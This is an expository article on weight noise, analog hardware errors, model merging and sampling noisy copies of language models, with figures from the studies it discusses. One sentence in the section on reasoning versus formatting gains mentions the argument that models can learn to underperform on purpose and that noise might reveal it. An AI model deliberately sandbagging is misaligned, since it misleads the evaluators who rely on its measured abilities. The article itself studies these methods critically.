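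The GO model also forgot less in later training. After the longer run, fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions raised the loss on the original web text to 3.49 for the ordinary model and 3.37 for GO. GO learned the new task about as fast as the ordinary model, so slower learning doesn't explain why it forgot less.

SAM did slightly better than GO when fine-tuning moved the weights a short distance, but GO did clearly better at a longer distance. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on C4, another collection of web text, and measured the loss at fixed distances from the starting weights. At a distance of about 1.1, the loss was 4.90 for the ordinary model, 3.37 for GO and 3.26 for SAM with ρ = 1. At about 3.9, it was 6.69 for GO and 8.26 for SAM.

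These distances are tiny compared with the length of the noise. Going by the units Chen and colleagues give, fine-tuning over a distance of 1.1 hurt the ordinary model more than random noise of length 282 did. This weakens their argument that random noise sets an upper limit on the harm from fine-tuning, at least for changes of equal length.

### Larger models and low-precision training

Watts and colleagues tested SAM during pretraining on models with 20 to 150 million weights. They pretrained 60-million-weight models on 192 billion tokens, with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on computer code. At the same loss on code, loss on the original kind of text had risen by about 0.1 in the SAM model and 0.5 in the ordinary one. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models' loss was often similar or slightly worse. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text, because the ordinary models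 became more sensitive.

They also found a way to use SAM with less compute. They took OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or AdamW. Compared with AdamW, SAM reduced the drop in test scores by 31% after fine-tuning on maths and by 40% after rounding the weights to 4 bits. The extra phase used only about 1.25% as many tokens as pretraining, so doubling its compute added little to the total.

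Kumar and colleagues found that training in low precision makes models more tolerant of later rounding. But rounding a model to even slightly fewer bits than it had used in training brought back most of the harm. Low precision also reduces how much a model can learn with a given number of weights, which offsets part of the benefit.

These tests of trained-in tolerance used small models by current standards. Chen and colleagues tried GO only on the 127-million-weight model, and Watts and colleagues tested no model with more than a billion weights.

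### Analog chips, where noise is unavoidable

Some experimental chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, apply the inputs as voltages, and add up the resulting currents to get the outputs. The conductance can't be set exactly, fluctuates between readings, and drifts over time. Each chip programmed with the same weights therefore holds a slightly different copy of them.

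According to *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training* (2024), current analog chips usually need networks trained to tolerate these errors. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) describes an early training method that adds random noise to the weights when calculating the network's outputs, but uses the clean weights to calculate gradients and make updates. The noise scale is a fixed fraction of the layer's largest weight and is recalculated after every update.

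*Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023) changed this method by using noisy weights to calculate the slopes as well, matching the noise to the chip's expected programming errors, and increasing it gradually during training. It also simulated the limited precision of the converters that turn digital numbers into voltages, and currents back into digital numbers.

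*AnalogNets* (2021) reports the accuracy of small networks after a simulated day of drift. One network scored 9.4% without retraining. Training with noise at 10% of the largest weight raised its accuracy to 95.4% with 8-bit converters, but only to 15.1% at the lowest converter precision tested. When training also simulated the converters, accuracy at that precision was 89.5%.

Noise at 10% of the largest weight has a relative size of 0.4 if that weight is four standard deviations from zero. If training keeps all weights within 2.5 standard deviations, the relative size is 0.25, about the size that halved Qwen2.5-7B's coding score. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't show that noise training would protect a language model's coding equally well. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), a survey of such chips, cites evidence that large networks retrained with noise can come within 1% of their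 digital accuracy, even after drift.

Language models have recovered less completely. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) simulated running Llama 3.1 8B on an analog chip and trained an adapter by reinforcement learning to compensate for the errors. Analog accuracy rose from 38.0% to 70.7%. Reinforcement learning also improved digital accuracy, so the gap between analog and digital fell only from nearly 30 points to about 15.

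As in pruning and rounding, errors do the most harm where inputs are large, so another option is to protect those signals. In one experiment, *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (2026) sends the eight channels with the largest inputs through a path with no input or output errors. In its tests on Llama-3-8B, only the attention matrices of the first six layers run on simulated analog hardware, so the rest of the model has no analog noise.

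*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a way to correct for the errors without retraining. Without the correction, language models fell to near-chance accuracy in most of the simulated settings. With it, Qwen3-8B and the 14-billion-weight Phi-4 came within 4 points of their digital accuracy when the output converters used 6 or 8 bits. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B had larger gaps, so the larger models again did better. All four tests were multiple-choice, so they may have missed some of the damage.

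## Averaging retrained copies

Noise and chip errors change a network's weights in directions unrelated to any task, while training changes them in useful directions. Two copies of a template trained on different data, or on the same data in a different order, end up with different weights. Averaging the copies weight by weight gives a network halfway between them. If that network works, there is at least one good setting of the weights that neither training run reached.

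Testing the average of noisy copies would reveal little about the copies themselves. If each of k copies is the original network plus independent noise of scale σ, their average is the original network plus noise of scale σ/√k. With 25 copies, the noise shrinks to a fifth, so the average can work even if every copy has lost skills. Copies trained on the same task share part of their change, which averaging keeps, and differ in the rest, which averaging shrinks.

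### Model soups

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet 72 times, each time with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They then averaged the copies' weights, instead of keeping only the best copy as was usual, and called the result a model soup.

A uniform soup averages the weights of every copy. A greedy soup starts with the copy that scores best on images held out from training, then tries adding the others in order of their scores. It keeps a copy only if the averaged network scores at least as well on those images as it did before. For CLIP, the greedy recipe kept five of the 72 copies.

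| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on five sets of unusual pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Best single copy | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
| Averaging the outputs of all copies | 81.19% | 50.77% |

The greedy soup came close to the ensemble in the last row, which needs 72 times as much computation per picture. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single copy on ImageNet, but better than the other 71.

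Wortsman and colleagues then took 58 copies of a much larger image model and made a greedy soup from 14 of them. The soup scored 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time, compared with 90.72% for the best single copy. On four text-classification tests with two language models, the greedy soup beat the best copy in six of eight cases and matched it in the other two. Most of these gains were under a point, and one gain of 0.7 points, on a test with 277 questions, amounts to two more correct answers.

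The second-order estimate explains why an average can beat its ingredients. Suppose two copies differ by Δ along a direction in which the loss has curvature λ. If the loss is a parabola there,

loss at the midpoint = average loss of the two copies − λΔ²/8

If the curvature is 4 and the two copies are 0.1 to either side of the minimum, each copy's loss is 0.02 above the minimum, and their average is at the minimum. The gain from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the copies. This fits the experiments, where averaging two copies helped more when their changes from the starting weights were closer to perpendicular. The formula stops working once the copies are so far apart that the loss between them is no longer a parabola.

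### The straight line between two networks

To see what lies between two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, one can test the blends

θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ_A + α · θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two ends. If the barrier is about zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured when in training this property appears. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with the images in a different random order. They then tested 30 evenly spaced blends of the two and counted the copies as connected if the barrier was under 2 percentage points.

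Of the networks copied before any training, only a small digit-reading one passed. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of guessing, even though both copies started from identical random weights. Copies made later were connected, but the split had to come after 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes, and after 20% for the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

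Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks, giving the copies a full-length training run after the split. The results were the same, so the outcome depends on the state of the network at the split rather than the length of training after it. Early training seems to settle which region the network will end up in.

Fine-tuned copies share all of their pretraining, so there is usually no loss barrier between them. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) found that image networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close together in the same loss basin, while networks trained from random weights ended up further apart in different basins.

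Language models can be exceptions. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can fall into a small number of separate basins, and that models in the same basin tend to handle unfamiliar examples the same way. The 100 BERT copies with very different scores on the HANS test may have fallen into separate basins.

### Swapped neurons

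Two networks can compute exactly the same function, yet averaging their weights can produce a useless network. Suppose each network has two inputs and two rectifier units. In network A, the first unit takes the first input and adds it to the output, while the second unit takes the second input and subtracts it. Network B is the same except that the two units are swapped.

| Network | Unit 1: weights on the two inputs, outgoing weight | Unit 2: weights on the two inputs, outgoing weight | Output for inputs 3 and 1 |
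|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 0, +1 | 0 and 1, −1 | 2 |
| B | 0 and 1, −1 | 1 and 0, +1 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 0.5 and 0.5, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5, 0 | 0 |

The average outputs zero for every input because its outgoing weights have cancelled. The weight vectors of A and B each have length 2 and lie about 3.5 apart, a relative distance of 1.7. Neither network is damaged, so a failed average is not evidence that the copies have lost capability. Swapping B's units back turns B into A, and the average then works as well as A does.

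Only the random starting weights and the order of the data determine which unit takes which job during training. A layer with 512 units has 512! possible orders, and *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a network with three such layers has about 10 to the power of 3,500 equivalent arrangements. Two networks trained from different random starts will almost certainly end up with different arrangements. Fine-tuned copies of a network inherit its arrangement, and small changes to the weights rarely give a unit a new job.

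Ainsworth and colleagues tested a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and others, which holds that most trained networks would have no barrier between them if their units were in matching order. They tried three ways of finding that order:

- Run the same examples through both networks and pair the units that respond most alike.
- Pair the units with the most similar weights, without using any data. Reordering one layer also reorders the inputs to the next, so the program matches one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes.
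- Search for the order that gives the midpoint the lowest loss, using a straight-through estimator like the one in quantization-aware training.

The third method gave the best results but needed by far the most computation. The second took seconds and did almost as well.

All three removed the barrier for networks that read handwritten digits. For ResNet-20, matching the weights left a barrier at the standard width, but the barrier shrank to zero as the layers got wider. On ImageNet, the best result was a 67% reduction in the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that no reordering can connect, although ordinary training might never produce one.

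So the order of the units explains much of the barrier between separately trained networks, but perhaps not all of it. A failed search doesn't prove that no good order exists, which makes the conjecture nearly impossible to refute for wide networks. Equivalent networks can also differ in how their weights are scaled. The one-rectifier networks with weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss, but their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), has an output about three times the correct size and a loss of 4.1. Reordering units can't fix this, because each network has only one.

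### When averaging fails

Copies that start from the same weights can still be hard to average. Wortsman and colleagues found that error rose between the weights of two copies of CLIP when one had trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, five to ten times the best rates. Copies trained at that rate had moved far from the starting weights. They were also less accurate individually, so the greedy recipe usually left them out.

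However, *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports that larger learning rates and stronger weight decay made merging more effective for both language models and image networks. High rates keep training out of sharp regions, as the 2/η rule predicts, but they also move copies further apart. If the first effect is stronger at moderate rates and the second at extreme ones, that could explain why high rates help in some cases and harm in others.

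Averaging copies that learned different tasks is harder still. If τ₁ to τₙ are the changes that fine-tuning made to the template θ₀, the average is

θ₀ + (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ) / n

With eight tasks, the average keeps only an eighth of each task's own change, plus whatever the other changes happen to contribute.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, fine-tuned eight copies of each of several language models, one for each of eight standard tests of language understanding, and then averaged each model's copies. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on four of the tests.

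| Test | Copy that trained on it | Average of eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.8% | 86.1% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 88.0% | 63.2% |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9% | 19.7% |

Dilution could explain scores returning towards the template's, but it doesn't explain the last row, because guessing on a yes/no test would give about 50%. On QQP, five different merging methods all scored exactly 63.2%, probably because the merged models gave the same answer to almost every question.

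Cao and colleagues merged 25 random groups of eight task adapters for Mistral-7B. In two thirds of the groups, at least one task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original scores on every task.

They also found that differences between the copies' internal signals predicted these failures well, while the size and sign of the conflicts between the copies' weight changes predicted them poorly. The signals should matter because a merged network that produces one compromise signal for two tasks can't match what both need. If the tasks need signals a distance D apart, the compromise must miss at least one of them by D/2 or more, a squared error of at least D²/4. With many tasks whose signals are all a distance D apart, the unavoidable squared error approaches D²/2.

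Researchers disagree about whether merging well is a property of the copy itself. *Will it Merge?* (2026) found that some fine-tuned changes merged well whichever others they were combined with, and that merging went better when the base model was close to the right answers before fine-tuning. But *Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that success depends on the merging method and the partner task. Its most consistent predictor of success was how closely the two tasks' loss gradients agreed.

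### Training copies for too long

Longer training makes copies better at their own tasks but can make them merge less well. Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned CLIP on eight image tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps. From step 256 to step 2,048, the copies' average accuracy on their own tasks rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the accuracy of models merged by three common methods fell by about 3 points. Horoi and colleagues attribute this drop to a small number of difficult examples that the copies memorize late in training and that merging mostly erases. Longer training did not worsen plain averaging of fully fine-tuned copies, though its scores were lower overall.

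*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) found that plain averaging did reduce performance. They trained adapters for Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights on maths, code, instructions, several languages and safety. Each adapter trained for 0.25 to 5 times the number of steps that minimised its loss on held-out data. At 5 times that number, averages of the adapters had lost 14 to 23 points.

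TIES drops the smallest changes in each copy and then, for each weight, averages only the changes that agree in sign with the majority. Kozodoi and colleagues found that it worked best with copies trained well past their own optimum, which contradicts Horoi's results for the same method. They suggest that their larger models and higher-capacity adapters explain the difference.

They also measured the loss barrier between pairs of copies. It grew steadily with training but stayed below 0.35, which they take as a sign that the copies never left the template's basin. But if the loss is in nats, as is usual, a barrier of 0.35 raises perplexity by about 40%, so by the end the copies were no longer connected in the strict sense.

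None of these findings establishes a distance at which averaging fails. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) notes that merging becomes impractical when copies drift far from their base model, and that there is no standard measure of compatibility. Cao and colleagues found that comparing weight changes is a poor way to predict failure, so there may be no single distance that holds across tasks.

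### Merging in released models

Developers now routinely average checkpoints. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the released 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 is the average of three checkpoints trained on the same data in different orders during the last phase of pretraining. The 13- and 32-billion-weight versions average four. The average equalled or beat the best single run for all six data mixes tested.

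The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of a single run, which together span about 8 billion tokens, and reports a consistent gain. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 merged checkpoints with the unmerged one. It reports no decisive gain from merging, and the developers kept the unmerged checkpoint.

*Command A* (2025) describes a language model made by merging copies that separate teams had trained in different skills. Its developers also averaged a specialist copy with its own starting model, which recovered much of what the specialist training had damaged.

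Tests of such mergers can overstate how well they work. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the gains from many merging methods shrink or vanish when a task requires several of the merged skills at once.

### Good midpoints between different copies

In the largest experiment, *Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) blended two 671-billion-weight models that DeepSeek had developed from the same base: V3-0324, which answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length first. None of the blends tested was broken, and scores on a maths competition and a conversation test improved smoothly as R1's share grew. Both tests are small, so they could have missed modest losses.

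The two models' weights differ only slightly. Klagges and colleagues measured the typical difference per weight in each matrix, and most of their figures lie around 1.5 to 2.5. These must be thousandths, since a difference of 1.5 would be many times the size of a typical weight. The difference between the models is therefore about the size of noise with σ = 0.002, and an equal blend differs from each model by about 0.001 per weight. Noise of that scale left Qwen2.5-7B's coding score intact, though DeepSeek's weights may differ in size from Qwen's.

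The average of two copies lies halfway between them. With more copies, the average can be further from the nearest one, but that distance is never more than about 0.71 times the largest gap between any two copies. An average also tends to be closer to the template than the copies are. If two copies each move a distance r from the template at right angles, their midpoint is only 0.71r from it. A good soup therefore shows that the space between the copies is usable, but it doesn't test other directions as far out as the copies. Chen's most harmful direction ruined models at the smallest step plotted, and an average of trained copies would never reveal such a direction.

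Copies also don't have to behave alike for their average to work. Klagges and colleagues made each blend begin its response with R1's marker for the start of reasoning, then checked whether the model closed the reasoning and moved on to an answer. Blends with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually did, and blends with less generally did not. The scores changed smoothly as R1's share increased, but this behavior changed almost all at once.

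Copies that differ only in their random seeds can disagree too. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) tested a small model that chooses among given answers. Two copies from the same training recipe disagreed on 9.5% of decisions, while their average differed from each of them on 5.2%. These figures imply that the average matched at least one copy on more than 99% of decisions. It was not measurably more accurate than the copies.

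## Making copies that differ but keep their skills

An average of trained copies is a single network, so it can't supply independent judgments. For that, one needs the copies themselves, each making its own mistakes. The cheapest way to produce them would be to add a little random noise to the template's weights. The argument that this could work has three premises:

1. Small changes to the weights leave a copy's skills intact.
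2. Changes to the weights alter a copy's behavior enough that it makes different mistakes from the template.
3. Some size of change does both at once.

Small weight changes could preserve a network's skills and large ones could shift its behavior, but it is possible that no single size of change does both. For example, a copy's mistakes might start to differ from the template's only when the copy starts making more mistakes.

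In his book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes "ems", artificial devices that closely mimic the signals in a particular person's brain. He assumes that people can copy ems and run them at different speeds. But he thinks nobody can usefully reorganize an em "beyond a limited set of tweaks", because complex brains remain poorly understood. He expects the range of workable tweaks to grow slowly and perhaps to add little value.

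An engineer can change an artificial network without understanding the changes, by adding random noise to copies of it, testing them and discarding those that fail.

### Whether skills survive

The noise experiments described earlier support the first premise, since Qwen2.5-7B could still code with noise up to about σ = 0.002. Gan and Isola tested many more copies with more noise, σ = 0.005. They made 500 noisy copies of each of several sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model and compared the copies' scores with the original's.

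On GSM8K, a school maths test, no copy of the half-billion-weight model matched the original, but 64% of the copies of the 32-billion-weight model matched or beat their original. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% for the smaller model to 60% for the larger.

This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that larger models have wider basins. The 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's, so σ = 0.005 should harm it roughly as much as σ = 0.0025 to 0.003 harms the smaller model. That lower range is near the edge of the smaller model's coding plateau.

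Chance could produce a share of 64% even if the noisy copies were no better than the original. A copy exactly as able as the original would gain some answers and lose others by chance, so it would match or beat the original slightly more than half the time. All 500 copies are also compared with the same original score, so if the original scored low by chance on that set of questions, most equally good copies would beat it.

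However, some gains are too large to be due to chance. Gan and Isola also counted copies that beat the original by set margins, including 5%, and found that they became steadily more common as model size increased. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If 10% of the answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points, so chance would almost never produce a gain of 4 or 5 points.

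The number of copies that fall short is harder to interpret, because a copy that lost one answer counts the same as a copy that lost everything. We can still reasonably conclude that many noisy copies of a large model keep a given skill, and that few copies of a small model do at this noise scale.

### How different the copies' mistakes are

How much must behavior change before a second copy is worth consulting? Suppose the template and a copy each answer a share a of the questions correctly, and a share f of the answers change between right and wrong, half in each direction. The copy then repeats this share of the template's mistakes:

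1 − f / (2(1 − a))

The table shows the result when both networks are right 80% of the time.

| Answers that change between right and wrong | Template's mistakes that the copy repeats |
|---|---|
| 5% | 87.5% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 32% (the two networks' mistakes are unrelated) | 20% |

A copy that answers 5% of questions differently from its template is easy to test, because a paired comparison can detect small losses in capability. But it repeats seven of every eight of the template's mistakes, so it offers little protection against the template's blind spots.

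Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared two ways of getting networks that make different predictions. They trained image classifiers from different random starting weights, and they altered a single trained classifier by moving its weights in random directions, switching off random units, or drawing new weights from bell curves fitted to its weights late in training.

They plotted each network's accuracy against its diversity, defined as the share of images on which it disagreed with a reference network, divided by its own error rate. The division matters because a less accurate network can disagree on more images. At any given accuracy, the separately trained networks disagreed with the reference more than the altered ones did. The gap widened with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

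Fort and colleagues also worked out how much disagreement to expect in two extreme cases. In the worse case, an alteration simply scrambles some of the reference network's labels at random. With C classes, a reference accuracy of a* and an altered accuracy of a, the two networks then disagree on a share

(C − 1)(a* − a) / (C·a* − 1)

of the images. In the better case, the two networks' mistakes have nothing to do with each other. If the reference network is 90% accurate on ten classes and the altered one is 88% accurate, they disagree on 2.3% of images in the worse case and 20.7% in the better one. In the worse case, nearly every disagreement is a new mistake. Even the separately trained networks fell short of the better case.

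Disagreement also helps less when both answers are wrong. Fort and colleagues fitted a curve to describe how labels change in altered versions of a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. On that curve, when 1% of the right labels change, about 36% of the wrong ones change too. The calculation assumes that a changed label is equally likely to become any other class, so most of the wrong labels that change would still be wrong. In practice more of them probably become right, since a network's second choice is often correct, but many of the changes would only show that the network was unsure.

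The two kinds of network differed most on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to classifiers trained to recognise animals and vehicles, then measured how far the predictions of five networks spread around their average.

| How they made the five networks | Spread of predictions |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
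| Different moments in one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve with a few shared directions of variation | 0.087 |
| Bell curve with each weight varying separately | 0.034 |

Their explanation is that each random start leads training to a different region of weight space, and networks in different regions compute different functions. A network altered after training stays in its region, so it can be quite far from the original in weight space and still make similar predictions. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's behavior changes.

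*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, gives the same explanation and adds that five separately trained networks need five times the computing, memory and storage of one, with little gain from more than about five. Noisy copies would avoid the extra training, and storing a seed for each takes almost no space, but every copy still has to run on every question.

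### Copies with different strengths

Gan and Isola come to a more hopeful conclusion about large language models. They scored 500 noisy copies on seven tests covering maths, coding, chemistry and putting the sentences of a story in order. Copies that improved most on one test tended to get worse on others. They measured this by ranking the copies on each test and calculating

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tests)

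D is 0 if the copies rank in the same order on every test and about 1 if their rankings on different tests are unrelated. It rose steadily with model size, which Gan and Isola take as evidence that many of the weight settings near a large model's are specialists, better at some tasks than others.

Chance could produce the same pattern. If all the copies of a large model were equally good at everything, chance alone would decide their ranking on each test. Their rankings on different tests would then be unrelated, so D would be close to 1 even though no copy was a specialist. In a small model, noise does broad damage, so the worst-hit copies would rank low on every test, which lowers D. D would therefore tend to rise with size whether or not the copies have different strengths.

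Gan and Isola also used k-means to sort the copies into clusters with similar strengths. The clusters are weak support, because k-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for. Their selection experiments provide the best test, which is whether a copy that does well on one set of questions also does well on new questions of the same kind.

If large language models do have specialists nearby, why did the altered image classifiers in Fort and colleagues' study differ so little? One reason may be that each classifier had learned only one task, and the researchers tested it on that task or close variants of it. Gan and Isola tried out this idea on a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. They added noise to 1,000 copies of it after each of three kinds of training and asked them to continue a straight line:

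- Without any training, noise hardly changed the predictions, and no copy came close to the line.
- After training on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, the copies continued the line as different kinds of curve, and some fitted it well.
- After training on straight lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect, and its copies barely differed.

Noise seems to create useful variety when training has left a network several plausible ways to continue. Gan and Isola leave open whether this also explains the variety among noisy copies of large language models.

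The two studies also measured different things. Fort and colleagues compared answers to individual images, while the ranking measure compares scores on whole tests. One copy could be slightly better at maths and another at chemistry, even if both repeat nine tenths of the template's mistakes.

### Sampling, selecting and voting

Gan and Isola turned the idea into a method called RandOpt:

1. Draw 5,000 random seeds and give each a noise scale of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
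2. Build the copy that goes with each seed and score it on 200 training questions for the task.
3. Keep the 50 copies with the highest scores.
4. For each new question, collect an answer from each of the 50 and return the most common one.

The copies don't exchange information until the vote, so a large cluster can test them all at once. A run with 2,000 copies of the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3 chat model took 3.2 minutes on 200 processors.

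RandOpt's noise scales are smaller than the 0.005 used in the main measurements. They are about the size of the coding plateau that Chen and colleagues measured in a 7-billion-weight model, though RandOpt used models as small as half a billion weights.

Selecting copies by their scores on 200 questions produces many false winners. If 10% of answers changed, a copy's score would differ from the original's by about 2.2 points by chance, and the luckiest of 5,000 equally good copies would appear about 8 points better. The results below therefore come from separate test questions, where that luck doesn't carry over. The model is Qwen2.5-3B.

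| Test | Original | Vote among 50 answers from the original | RandOpt: vote among 50 selected copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 10.0% | 12.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.8% | 82.5% | 87.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 58.6% | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| OlympiadBench (competition maths) | 24.5% | 21.8% | 39.2% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 69.5% | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 54.7% | 57.3% | 56.5% |
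| USPTO (classifying chemical reactions) | 38.5% | 43.2% | 42.3% |

The middle column matters because voting helps even without noise in the weights. The most common of a model's varied answers is often better than a single try. On the last three tests, voting with the original model recovered most or all of the gain. On the maths tests, the selected copies added much more than voting did.

Results for other models were similar in maths and better in coding. The original OLMo 3 chat model scored 65.9% on MBPP, compared with 60.5% when voting among its own answers and 75.1% with RandOpt.

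Gan and Isola found that the best copy did substantially better than the original on the tests they examined, which shows that some differences between copies are real. Fifty copies voting together did much better than one. Part of the improvement may come from copies making different mistakes, and part from the ordinary benefit of voting.

### Better reasoning or better formatting

GSM8K's checker looks for the final answer after a particular marker and counts a correct answer elsewhere as wrong, so the successful copies could have raised their scores just by formatting answers better. Gan and Isola therefore sorted the 1,319 answers from the selected copies of Qwen2.5-3B by what had changed.

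| Result compared with the original | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right before and after | 55.4% |
| The original had the right number in the wrong format | 19.0% |
| The original had the wrong number | 12.3% |
| Right before, wrong after | 0.7% |

The first row is the total score of 86.7% minus the shares of the other two kinds of right answer. About three fifths of the newly right answers therefore came from fixing the format. By this count the original was strictly right on about 56% of the questions, compared with 79.8% in the earlier table, so the two comparisons must have used different checking rules or settings.

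The 12.3% is also an upper limit on what the noise contributed to reasoning, because it includes mistakes that voting alone would have fixed. Formatting may explain a good part of the jump on Countdown too, since the prompt asks the model to put its working and answer inside special tags, and the original model scored very low. This is a guess, because Gan and Isola published the breakdown only for GSM8K.

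A large part of the GSM8K gains from GRPO, an established reinforcement learning method, also came from fixing the format.

Alternatively, the noise may have released skills that earlier training had suppressed. Some researchers have argued that models can learn to underperform and that random noise can undo this. Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their results, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo 3, whose developers published its training data and methods.

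The paper reports several limits of RandOpt. It gave no gain on a network without pretraining or on a 0.1-billion-weight GPT-2, and it struggled with small models generally. The gains level off as the model or the number of copies grows, so the copies may not reach skills far beyond the original's. Running 50 copies takes 50 times as much compute per question. Voting works only when there is one short answer to vote on, and it's unclear how to combine 50 different stories.

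To reduce computation, Gan and Isola trained a single model on answers from the 50 copies. It scored 84.3% on GSM8K, between the original's 79.8% and the 87.1% from voting, but the result is one network instead of a set of different copies.

### Copies that nobody has tested

RandOpt discards 99 of every 100 copies, and a copy drawn at random may well be worse than the original model. At σ = 0.005, more than a third of the copies of the largest Qwen2.5 model and all copies of the smallest scored below their originals on GSM8K.

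The odds get worse when a copy must keep many skills. If it has a 60% chance of matching the original on each of seven tests, and the results are independent, it will match on all seven only about 3% of the time. Many of the shortfalls would be too small to matter, but finding out which ones requires testing.

RandOpt doesn't solve this problem, because it selects copies for one task at a time. The copies that gain most on one task tend to lose on others, so a copy selected for maths may have become worse at chemistry. Refusal of harmful requests also needs its own test, because it varied far more than capability across Badkur and Dak's noisy copies.

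Testing all the skills takes more questions than RandOpt's 200. Suppose a copy is exactly as good as its template but 5% of its answers differ, and an evaluator wants to be 95% sure that it has lost no more than 2 points on each of seven skills. With 1,000 questions per skill, the copy would pass all seven tests only about one time in five. With 3,000 per skill, it would pass almost every time, but each candidate would have to answer 21,000 questions.

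Gan and Isola describe a 2020 method by Mehrtash and colleagues that averages the predictions of randomly altered networks without selecting among them, and tunes only the amount of noise. Averaging can hide the faults of a single bad copy, so it doesn't ensure that each copy works on its own.

### Adding noise and then retraining

Two research groups working on security made varied copies of one image classifier and then repaired them with further training. They wanted to defend against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. If a company installs the same network in every car, stickers that make one car misread a road sign will probably fool them all.

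Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, proposed that each car make its own altered copies of a trained network. For each copy, their program adds noise to every weight matrix, drawn uniformly between w times the matrix's smallest weight and w times its largest. It then retrains the copy until accuracy on held-out images hasn't improved for five passes through the data. The defaults were w = 0.2 and 20 copies.

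This noise is large for a language model. If a matrix's extreme weights lie four standard deviations from zero, w = 0.2 gives a relative size of about 0.46, and w = 0.5, the largest value in Song and colleagues' main results, gives about 1.15. Qwen2.5-7B lost its entire coding score at an estimated relative size of 0.30. Song and colleagues measured accuracy after retraining, so their results show how much damage training can repair, but not how much skill survived the noise itself.

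A vote among the retrained copies equalled or slightly exceeded the original networks' scores of 99.4% on handwritten digits, 79.6% on photographs in ten classes and 96.6% on German road signs. Retraining needed fewer passes through the data than training from scratch, 11 instead of 44 for the photographs with w = 0.1. A small computer of the kind that might go in a car retrained 20 road-sign copies in about 45 minutes.

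Adding more copies to the vote barely improved accuracy on the photographs. Individual copies were right about 80% of the time, which left many mistakes for a vote to correct, but Song and colleagues found that the copies' outputs were highly correlated. A vote among networks trained from scratch was less than 2 points more accurate than a vote among the copies.

Disagreement between copies was still a useful sign that a label might be wrong. When all the copies gave an ordinary image the same label, that label was nearly always right, but when they disagreed, the majority label was right only about 60% of the time.

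The copies did much better on images made to fool the original. Three copies gave conflicting labels to about half of these images, which exposed the attack, and 20 copies did so for more than 90%. With enough noise, the majority label was right for 98% of the attacks on the photographs (w = 0.3) and on the road signs (w = 0.5). Copies of the digit network did less well, while digit networks trained from scratch withstood nearly all the attacks.

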